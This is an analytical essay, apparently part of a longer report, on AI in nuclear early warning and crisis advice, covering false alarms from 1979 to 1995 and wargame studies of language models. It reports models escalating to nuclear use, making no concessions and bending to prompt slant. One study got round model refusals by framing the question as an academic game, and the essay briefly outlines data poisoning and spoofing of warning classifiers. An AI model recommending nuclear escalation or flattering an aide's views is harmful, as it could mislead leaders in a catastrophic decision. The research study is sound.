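On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. This corrects the usual account that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. The alarm lasted about six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Radar sites had also detected nothing.

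The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave President Carter its timing in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). At 2:26 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and within seconds it showed 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then another 220 that had supposedly already landed. Officers ended the conference after 32 minutes.

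The cause was a 46-cent chip at NORAD that was randomly writing the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Hart and Goldwater write that officers distrusted the display within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. Engineers then installed an automatic check to stop such messages, but it missed the same fault on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

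One of these alarms almost reached the president. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Odom called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States would have to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits a three o'clock call. The figure of 2,200 also looks like an error the faulty chip would produce, though 250 does not.

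The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five, and he distrusted the satellites (Physics Today, *Nuclear false alarm*). Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as rocket launches, and engineers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

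On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising off Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm went as far as President Yeltsin and ended some minutes later, when tracking data showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how seriously the Russian command took it. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Russia's warning system, points out that officers have so little time that they must assess a warning almost automatically and may be unable to recognise an error.

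Better sorting of sensor data would have prevented only one of these four alarms, the 1983 Soviet alarm, and engineers fixed that problem without machine learning. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a large rocket in flight. Software with access to Norway's launch notice could have matched it to the rocket, but a clerk could have done the same. The 1980 fault arose after the computers had analysed the sensor data. In 1979 the screens showed a careful simulation of a Soviet attack, so a good classifier given the same data should have labelled it an attack.

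### How much to believe an alarm

How far officers should believe an alarm depends partly on how often the detector makes mistakes. It also depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm. Let p be the base rate, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the chance of a false alarm each time it checks. The chance that an alarm is real is

(d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

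The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. On a quiet day, perhaps 1 check in 100,000 would coincide with an attack. Ten million checks would then include 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 1% likely to be real. In a severe crisis, perhaps 1 check in 100 would coincide with an attack. Out of 100,000 checks, the same detector would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise 99 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real.

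These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true base rate. In a crisis, officials have to estimate it, and fear can push their estimate too high. If they assumed 1 in 100 when the true rate was 1 in 10,000, they would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real when the correct figure was 9%.

The political climate seems to have mattered in 1979. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, credits low tension between Washington and Moscow with making officers sceptical from the start. According to the National Security Archive, relations were already difficult, but there was no crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

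The table applies the formula to better detectors and to pairs of detectors. The second row assumes that software removes 80% of false alarms without missing any attacks, as the Space Force's classifier did with false tracks in its trial.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real, quiet day (base rate 1 in 100,000) | Chance that the attack is real, crisis (base rate 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One detector reports an attack | 1% | 91% |
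| The same, after software removes 80% of false alarms | 5% | 98% |
| Two independent detectors both report an attack | 91% | More than 99.9% |
| Two independent detectors, but only one reports an attack | 0.01% | 9% |

So AI that worked as intended would give crews fewer false alarms and good reason to believe those that remained. On a quiet day, raising the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 5% would hardly matter. In a crisis, the chance that an alarm was false would fall from 9% to 2%, which might convince advisers who would otherwise have waited.

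That confidence is justified only for the kinds of error that the software reduces. Suppose it filters out sunlight and space debris but does nothing about a simulation that leaks into the live system. An alarm like the one in 1979 would be as likely as before, but officers who had watched the software perform well for years would believe the alarm more readily.

### What a second sensor adds

If two detectors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and their errors are independent, both will raise one at the same time once in a million checks. This is why the United States compares satellite data with radar. When an attack is unlikely, agreement between the two raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 91%.

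A second detector is just as useful when it detects nothing. In the crisis example, one alarm makes an attack 91% likely. If the second detector should have picked up the attack but didn't, the likelihood falls to 9%. The lack of radar confirmation in 1979 and 1983 counted as evidence against an attack in the same way.

Glide vehicles weaken this check. Radar detects them so late that a blank screen is no evidence against an attack until the last few minutes. If satellites reported ballistic missiles, a president could see the estimated probability of an attack drop from 91% to 9% once the radars had had time to detect them and found nothing. With gliders, the estimate would stay at 91% until it was too late to launch before impact.

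Using the same software for both sensors can weaken the check too. Suppose one program processes the infra-red and the radar data, and once in 10,000 checks a fault makes both seem to show an attack. False agreement would then happen about 100 times in a million checks instead of once. On a quiet day, an alarm confirmed by both sensors would be about 9% likely to be real instead of 91%, even though the screen would still show them in agreement.

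The 1980 alarm shows why separate channels matter. Strategic Air Command received some data directly from the sensors and some through NORAD's computers, and only the NORAD channel showed missiles. Duty officers had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of attack, but after the alarm the command required them, under most conditions, to compare the two channels first. An AI system that merged all the data into a single picture, as the Pentagon's newest project aims to do, could remove that comparison.

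Engineers can avoid this by showing each sensor's result beside the combined one. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (2025), Jack Higgins of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours nuclear reductions, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data as a further protection, so that bad data in one set would not mislead them all. This would help, but probably less than adding a second kind of sensor. Most available recordings come from the same satellites and test launches, so separately trained models could still share blind spots.

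### What AI could improve

Warning satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming crews with irrelevant detections. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem in 1980, and the Space Force's classifier is an attempt to ease it. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) cites published work suggesting that learning algorithms could also help radars tell targets from clutter, which would in principle reduce false alarms.

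AI could also look for faults in the warning system itself. A program that had learned what normal messages look like could have flagged the false alarm of June 1980, when the system showed hundreds of missiles that no sensor had reported, including some that had supposedly landed without exploding. But simpler measures can do much of this. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how NORAD added programs that traced each message to make sure the output matched the input, gave its own staff a display of what it was sending to others, and stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD also built a separate test centre for $16 million. It had asked for separate test computers before that alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

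Faster checking could give leaders more time. On Blair's schedule, crews have three minutes to judge the first satellite data, so software could save at most three minutes, a large gain for a president with about seven minutes to decide. Software cannot make the radar evidence arrive sooner. It may help more by dismissing false alarms sooner. The 1979 error lasted six minutes, which would use up most of a president's time to decide.

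Specialists disagree about whether faster analysis by AI would give leaders more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists longer decision time among the possible benefits of AI and shorter decision time among its risks. Participants at a February 2025 workshop thought that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They also noted that governments could create decision time in other ways, possibly at less risk, and that nobody had compared the options.

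The workshop participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI. Another paper, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, places it among the uses with much higher stakes. The difference is mostly in the kind of software. The workshop was describing older, rule-based programs that combine sensor data, whereas the paper is concerned with newer systems that may make confident mistakes. Even so, it is hard to call early warning low-stakes with any software, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 involved no machine learning.

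### Learning from attacks that never happened

With no real nuclear attacks to learn from, a classifier has to learn mainly from test launches. The Soviet Union alone carried out 50 to 60 a year around 1980, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Hruby and Miller (2021) expect engineers to fill the gaps with simulated data. For a familiar missile, engineers might only need to add simulated data to real recordings. For a new one, they would rely more on physical models of how its rocket burns. They also have very few examples of warning systems failing.

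Tests can therefore prove less than they seem to. The Space Force's classifier discarded no real event in its trial, but if the 100,000 tracks had the usual mix of false and real ones, only about 83 were real launches. A classifier that missed one launch in 28 would still have had a 5% chance of catching all 83. To show by the same standard that its classifier catches at least 99% of launches, the Space Force would need to test it on about 300 launches without a miss. At the rate of launches it reported, collecting that many would take four or five years. They would also all be test launches and satellite launches, so the results would not show how well the classifier handles an attack by hundreds of missiles at once.

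Training on simulated attacks brings back the problem of 1979 in a new form. If a model's only examples of large attacks are simulations, an exercise that leaked into the live data would match them better than a real attack would. More capable models may learn more from simulations, but engineers still could not check the models' answers against a real attack.

Training examples are especially scarce for glide vehicles because few countries have tested long-range gliders, and an enemy's sensors may have recorded only a handful of flights. Crews have also relied on a missile's direction to dismiss harmless launches. Most Soviet tests went nowhere near North America, so officers cleared them quickly. But a Soviet test in March 1980 led to a threat conference because the area one of the missiles might hit included American territory. A glider's possible landing area is far larger, so test flights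 could produce more alarms of this kind, and a model trained on few examples would not help much in resolving them.

An enemy could also try to deceive the software. Hruby and Miller describe two methods. In data poisoning, someone inserts misleading examples into the training data, and the fault may stay hidden until the system makes a mistake. In spoofing, someone alters the input to a finished model, for instance by changing an image in ways a person would not notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers often demonstrate spoofing on digital pictures. Spoofing an infrared satellite would be much harder, because the enemy would have to control the heat that the satellite detects or break into the network that carries its data.

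A nuclear-armed enemy would gain little from faking an attack, because the victim might launch a real one against it. It would gain more from making a real attack look like clutter. A third country or a terrorist group might want to cause a false alarm, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done so by tampering with a nuclear warning system. Even the possibility of tampering could do harm in a crisis, because leaders who suspected it would have less reason to trust a system that showed no attack.

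Confidence scores can also mislead without any enemy action. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms, and it gives a new detection a score of 0.99. That score means a 99% chance of attack only if attacks and false alarms are equally common. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.1%. With the crisis rate of 1 in 100, it would be 50%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but the base rate depends on politics, which the sensor data do not include. A classifier may also give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data, because it can only choose among the categories it has.

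### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In 1980, Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater agreed, writing that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines. But the GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

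Whether people would correct an AI system as reliably depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), the largest experiment on it in a military setting, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

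Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. The advice was right only about half the time, so it would have contradicted them in about half of the rounds. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they gave way in nearly half of all disagreements. Among those advised by AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people with some knowledge, and 16% for those who knew most. Participants trusted a well-tested human slightly more than a well-tested AI system, but they trusted an AI system still in training more than a human still in training.

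These results measure how readily people defer, which is not always a mistake. In practice rounds the average participant identified 2.65 of five aircraft, barely better than chance, so it was reasonable to take advice from something described as well tested. Warning officers are much better at their jobs than that. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because junior staff do this kind of identification, but their finding about knowledge suggests that training changes how people respond. People who got more practice answers right were also less likely to switch.

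In more recent work, people's only task is to check AI output, which is closer to the role of a warning officer. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI system had extracted from tables in company emissions reports, accepting each one or flagging it as wrong. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Participants who had to correct each figure they flagged accepted more wrong ones, apparently to avoid the extra work. In other experiments, warning people that the AI might be wrong made them less likely to follow bad advice, but they still made more errors than people without AI help.

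Trained crews have made such mistakes in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated target identification and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. Patriot crews had seconds to act and expected enemy missiles, so their situation was closer to a nuclear alert in a crisis than checking emissions reports is.

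The historical record supports some trust in human checks. Crews have resolved every serious alarm on the public record. There have been about seven, counting the five the GAO lists for 1979 and 1980 and the alarms of 1983 and 1995. But that is a small sample, and a check that failed one time in three would still have about a 6% chance of resolving all seven.

The officers in those cases could also check the faulty output against something else. In 1980 they had direct data from the sensors. Petrov had his own idea of what an American attack would look like, and he knew that the satellites were unreliable. An officer who has only an AI system's conclusion and confidence score has much less to check the conclusion against. If officers gave way to false AI alarms as often as Horowitz and Kahn's participants gave way to advice, they would catch only about half of them. An independent sensor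 with the error rate used above would catch 999 in every 1,000.

Good software could also weaken the skills that make people useful as a check. McDonnell and colleagues include loss of skill among the risks of AI in nuclear operations. A crew that examines two doubtful tracks an hour instead of nine gets less practice at telling real ones from false ones. But too many false alarms are also dangerous. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause crews to ignore a real one, and a classifier that removed most false alarms would help prevent that.

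Human review can add only so much during a real alert, because warning crews must state how confident they are before any radar evidence arrives. If AI had already sorted the satellite data, officers would mostly be checking the software against its own output at that stage, unless they could also see the raw detections.

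## How does advice from AI affect decisions in a nuclear crisis?

An AI system with no control over nuclear weapons could still influence a launch decision by advising a leader or their staff on how to respond to a warning. No government proposes to let a model make that decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision. Most experiments have nevertheless given language models the leader's role, because researchers can then run hundreds of simulated crises without human volunteers. These simulations are evidence of what a model might recommend, but much weaker evidence of whether a person would follow its advice.

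### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, now several generations old, by having each play all eight nations in a fictional world. A game lasted 14 simulated days, and each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Every model played ten games from each of three starting points: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyber attack. All five escalated early, and none showed a clear trend back towards calm.

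GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, and it ended one explanation with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. No developer would sell such a model as an adviser, but Rivera and colleagues warned that users can remove safety training fairly easily.

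In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models against each other in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had the better nuclear force, and the other had the larger army and a leader who liked taking risks.

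In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

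In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one aimed at cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game, and the other two cases, both by GPT-5.2, came from a rule that made some moves go further than the player intended. Claude often threatened an all-out attack but never carried one out.

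No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender. The most accommodating move they made was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7% of moves. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but after an opponent's nuclear strike or threat of a strategic nuclear strike, they did so only 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

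Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to GPT-5.2. Without one, it reached the tactical threshold in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the threshold in all of its games and won six of eight. Payne suggests that its training, in which people rate a model's answers, had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But the games with deadlines also had different and more frightening storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

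### What the 95% figure measures

The 95% figure is a share of games, not of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary otherwise sceptical of such studies, describes it as how often models "reached for the nuclear trigger". Payne's tables imply a much lower rate per decision. The models made about 650 moves. Before the final turn of each game, 28 moves were at or above the tactical threshold, and the final turns can have added at most 42 more, so the rate was between 4% and 11% of moves. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had a 7% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, about nine games in ten would include at least one crossing.

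Payne counts every action valued at 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are only threats of a strategic attack. Payne notes that a side made such a threat three times before either had used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three separate games in which neither side later fired a nuclear weapon, the share of games with actual nuclear use would still be 17 of 21, or 81%.

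The scoring also favoured escalation. Victory depended on territory, and a player gained territory by choosing a more violent action than its opponent. A player could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, provided the other side did not do the same in that turn. Real leaders would expect to lose cities in return, which is the main reason they hold back. A player that conceded could only lose territory unless the opponent conceded more. The scoring does not fully justify the models' choices, since nobody told them to value territory above survival, but it makes their lack of concessions less surprising.

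Some prompts were close to instructions to launch a nuclear attack. The storyline in which Gemini chose all-out war included the claims that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In another storyline, defeat would lead to the overthrow of the government and the execution of its leaders.

Random accidents also escalated the games. Each time a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never with a milder one. Only the player affected knew that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes the design of this rule, which produced two of the three all-out wars. Accidents belong in a crisis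 simulation because real crises have had them. But nobody knows how often they would occur, so the game cannot be used to estimate how likely they are to cause a war.

The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

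### One model, very different answers

Two studies published in August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. In one, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, gave it and seven other models 151 short scenarios written by specialists. Half were about how far to escalate a crisis. Each model acted as an adviser to a real country and picked one option from a list. The researchers varied the wording and the country and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

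Touchent (2026) designed a much harsher test in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a ten-round game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and that there would be no retaliation, and it did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of its runs, even when it was already winning. Touchent presented the test as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

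The same model recommended nuclear use almost never or almost always, depending on the question it was asked. Other researchers have changed one or two features of a game to find out how much each matters. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral 7B. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, let models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The table gives the main results.

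| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | An added instruction to write out all analysis in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6's launches when already winning rose from 40% to 93% |
| Touchent | The same instruction, but in favour of Japanese | Launches fell from 93% to 37% |
| Jensen and colleagues | The country advised was North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threats or use rose from 10% to 31% of answers, averaged over all models |
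| Jensen and colleagues | Added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike | Nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models |
| Elbaum and Panter | An added request to think about de-escalation | Average escalation score fell by 57% |
| Elbaum and Panter | A setting that makes the model's answers less random | Average escalation score fell by 48% |
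| League and Dawson | One side received the goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms | The models had found peaceful ways out before, but now used nuclear weapons |

Differences in the advice given to different countries may be partly justified, because North Korea's position differs from America's and the models often referred to a state's real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Differences caused by the language a model reasons in are harder to justify.

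Researchers disagree about why the models are so ready to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the training text. They argue that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, that governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter, and that few authors have written about how to accept defeat. League and Dawson suspect that the cause is the goals researchers set. They admit that their three set-ups, with a few runs each, cannot settle the question, but estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could.

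Goals clearly matter, but Touchent's results suggest that other factors do too. With the same English prompt and the two sides evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. The difference must come from how developers built or trained the two models. A government could therefore get very different advice by changing supplier.

### Experts and models in the same game

Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support the newspaper headline that AI models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people with AI models, though in a game without nuclear options. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams of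 advisers.

The models chose roughly half of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon select targets automatically.

Some of the models' failures would matter in an adviser. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. The simulated advisers hardly argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The model may have been following the first priority, which was to protect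 American lives.

Developers have replaced all three of these models, and newer ones may do better. Matching experts may also not be the right standard, because most of the students and professionals in Weiner and Kütt's simulation, with 15 minutes to decide, chose to launch nuclear weapons.

### How advice could change a leader's mind

None of these experiments had a person make a nuclear decision with a model's advice, which Jensen and colleagues list as future work. The closest evidence is Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on identifying aircraft, in which people deferred to an adviser in nearly half of disagreements. That result may not apply to a president deciding whether to launch, who has far more at stake than a volunteer looking at a picture and may already have strong views.

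AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine that contradicts it. That is plausible for a president who knowingly asks a chatbot whether to launch. But confidence does not protect a president from the influence that worries Shanahan, when staff have already used a model without the president's knowledge.

AI advice could affect a decision by limiting the options a leader considers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined or qualified options already on the list, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A model limited to the original list would not have mentioned them. Even with a longer list, a model may leave some options unused, as Payne's models did with all eight concessions.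 A president who saw only a model's top three recommendations might then never consider making a concession. Lists written by people can leave out such options too, as Weiner and Kütt's strike sheets did.

An AI model's numerical estimate can look like a measurement when it is a guess. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance that China will answer an American strike with nuclear weapons, when the true chance is 6%. Even 50 identical crises would hardly reveal the error, because planners would expect one nuclear response at 2% and three at 6%, and no such crises have occurred. League and Dawson also point out that running one model many times gives a precise measure of that model, including its biases, so an average over a thousand runs can be precise and still wrong. The danger is greatest when a leader is close to striking first, because a few percentage points could then change the decision,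 and no model's estimate is reliable to within a few percentage points.

A model's advice can also change when it is asked the same question again. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some attempts and something milder in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Asking several times is an easy remedy, and so is asking more than one model, although models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.

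Models may also tend to agree with the person asking. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support their own views. The wargames did not test this directly, but they found that some models respond to the slant of a question. An aide who believed the country's survival was at stake would probably say so in the prompt, which would make DeepSeek or GPT-5.2 somewhat more likely to suggest a nuclear option. The aide might then present the answer as independent support. Asking a single model to act out a debate between advisers would not necessarily help, because Lamparth and colleagues' simulated teams showed little disagreement.

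Speed makes bad advice from AI harder to correct. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in the early days, before officials had time to discard them. A model can produce a full set of options in seconds, before any human adviser has spoken. With about seven minutes to decide, a president would have little chance to find their flaws. If other models behave like GPT-5.2, their advice might also become more aggressive as a deadline approaches, although strictly limiting what staff write in the prompt might reduce that.

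### The case for asking a model

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use language models to study how a war might escalate. He wants people to make every decision about targets and courses of action. But planners in a war with China would have to judge how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response, and he thinks a model could help them as one input among several.

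Peters gives the example of an American conventional attack on a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. A model that included China's aims, its forces and profiles of its leaders might forecast a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He invented these figures to illustrate the idea. A commander ordered to use nuclear weapons could also ask the model which strike was most likely to end the fighting. He concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

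It is difficult to tell whether models can predict reactions better than people can. In Payne's games, Claude predicted its opponent's next move to within 50 points on the escalation scale 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. This test is lenient at the lower end of the scale, where 50 points covers everything from a formal protest to raids across a border. The models were also predicting other models rather than people, and they sometimes failed at critical moments. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding a real attack, predicted another threat anyway, and lost to a nuclear strike.

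Leader profiles are another weak point. Peters's forecast depends on them, but much cruder personality descriptions had no effect on the models in Lamparth and colleagues' game. Payne's models largely kept their own styles whichever of the two leaders they played. Planners would learn little about China from a model that plays Xi Jinping much as it plays an American president.

The case for using models to question human assumptions is stronger than the case for using them to calculate probabilities. An objection can be useful even if the model that raises it is unreliable, because people can check it. Claude did something like this in Payne's most alarming storyline, in which the enemy was reported to be about to launch. In its first turn, Claude pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on it might cause the nuclear war Claude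 was trying to prevent. It sent its forces back to their starting positions and went on to win. Staff could ask a model for the best argument that a warning is false, or for a response that nobody has listed, and lose little if the answer is poor.

Models would also save time if planners used them before a crisis. League and Dawson expect software to play hundreds of war games in hours, while human teams need months to play dozens. Payne adds that planners could use models to explore how alliances or deterrence might break down, without needing volunteers to act out a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie think games played by models reveal more about the models than about people. They would rather have models support human players by writing scenarios, suggesting how an enemy might react and searching hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. In peacetime, experts could take weeks to check the results.

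Elbaum and Panter call proposals to restrict language models in national security work premature, arguing that officials will use the models anyway and that simple changes make them less aggressive. Adding fewer than 50 words about de-escalation to the prompt eliminated nuclear strikes in their game. But they tested one small model in one scenario, ten times for each change, and a short instruction could presumably also make a model more aggressive. Advice to escalate less is also not always better. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in Payne's games without deadlines, and its opponents came to exploit that restraint.

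### What the war with Iran adds

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest recent case of AI supporting combat decisions, though not nuclear ones. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used AI to follow hundreds of thousands of moving objects and divide the targets among their forces. Iran used it to track tankers and American helicopters. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, about one every four minutes. People could still have been checking targets at that pace, since 200 officers sharing the work would each have had about two a day to review.

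The Minab school strike is not firm evidence that AI advice failed, unless an investigation establishes that software chose the school or mislabelled it.

Conventional targeting also differs from nuclear planning in ways that limit the comparison. AI Frontiers describes a repeated cycle in which each side found a target, attacked it, checked whether it was destroyed and tried again if necessary. Officers in such a campaign can learn within days which of a system's recommendations to distrust. Nuclear planners need less help finding targets, because theirs are mostly large, fixed and chosen long before, and they would have no second attempt to learn from. An officer who had come to trust AI during thousands of conventional strikes would have little evidence that it deserved the same trust in a nuclear crisis.

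## Could AI tracking and fast conventional missiles threaten a country's nuclear forces?

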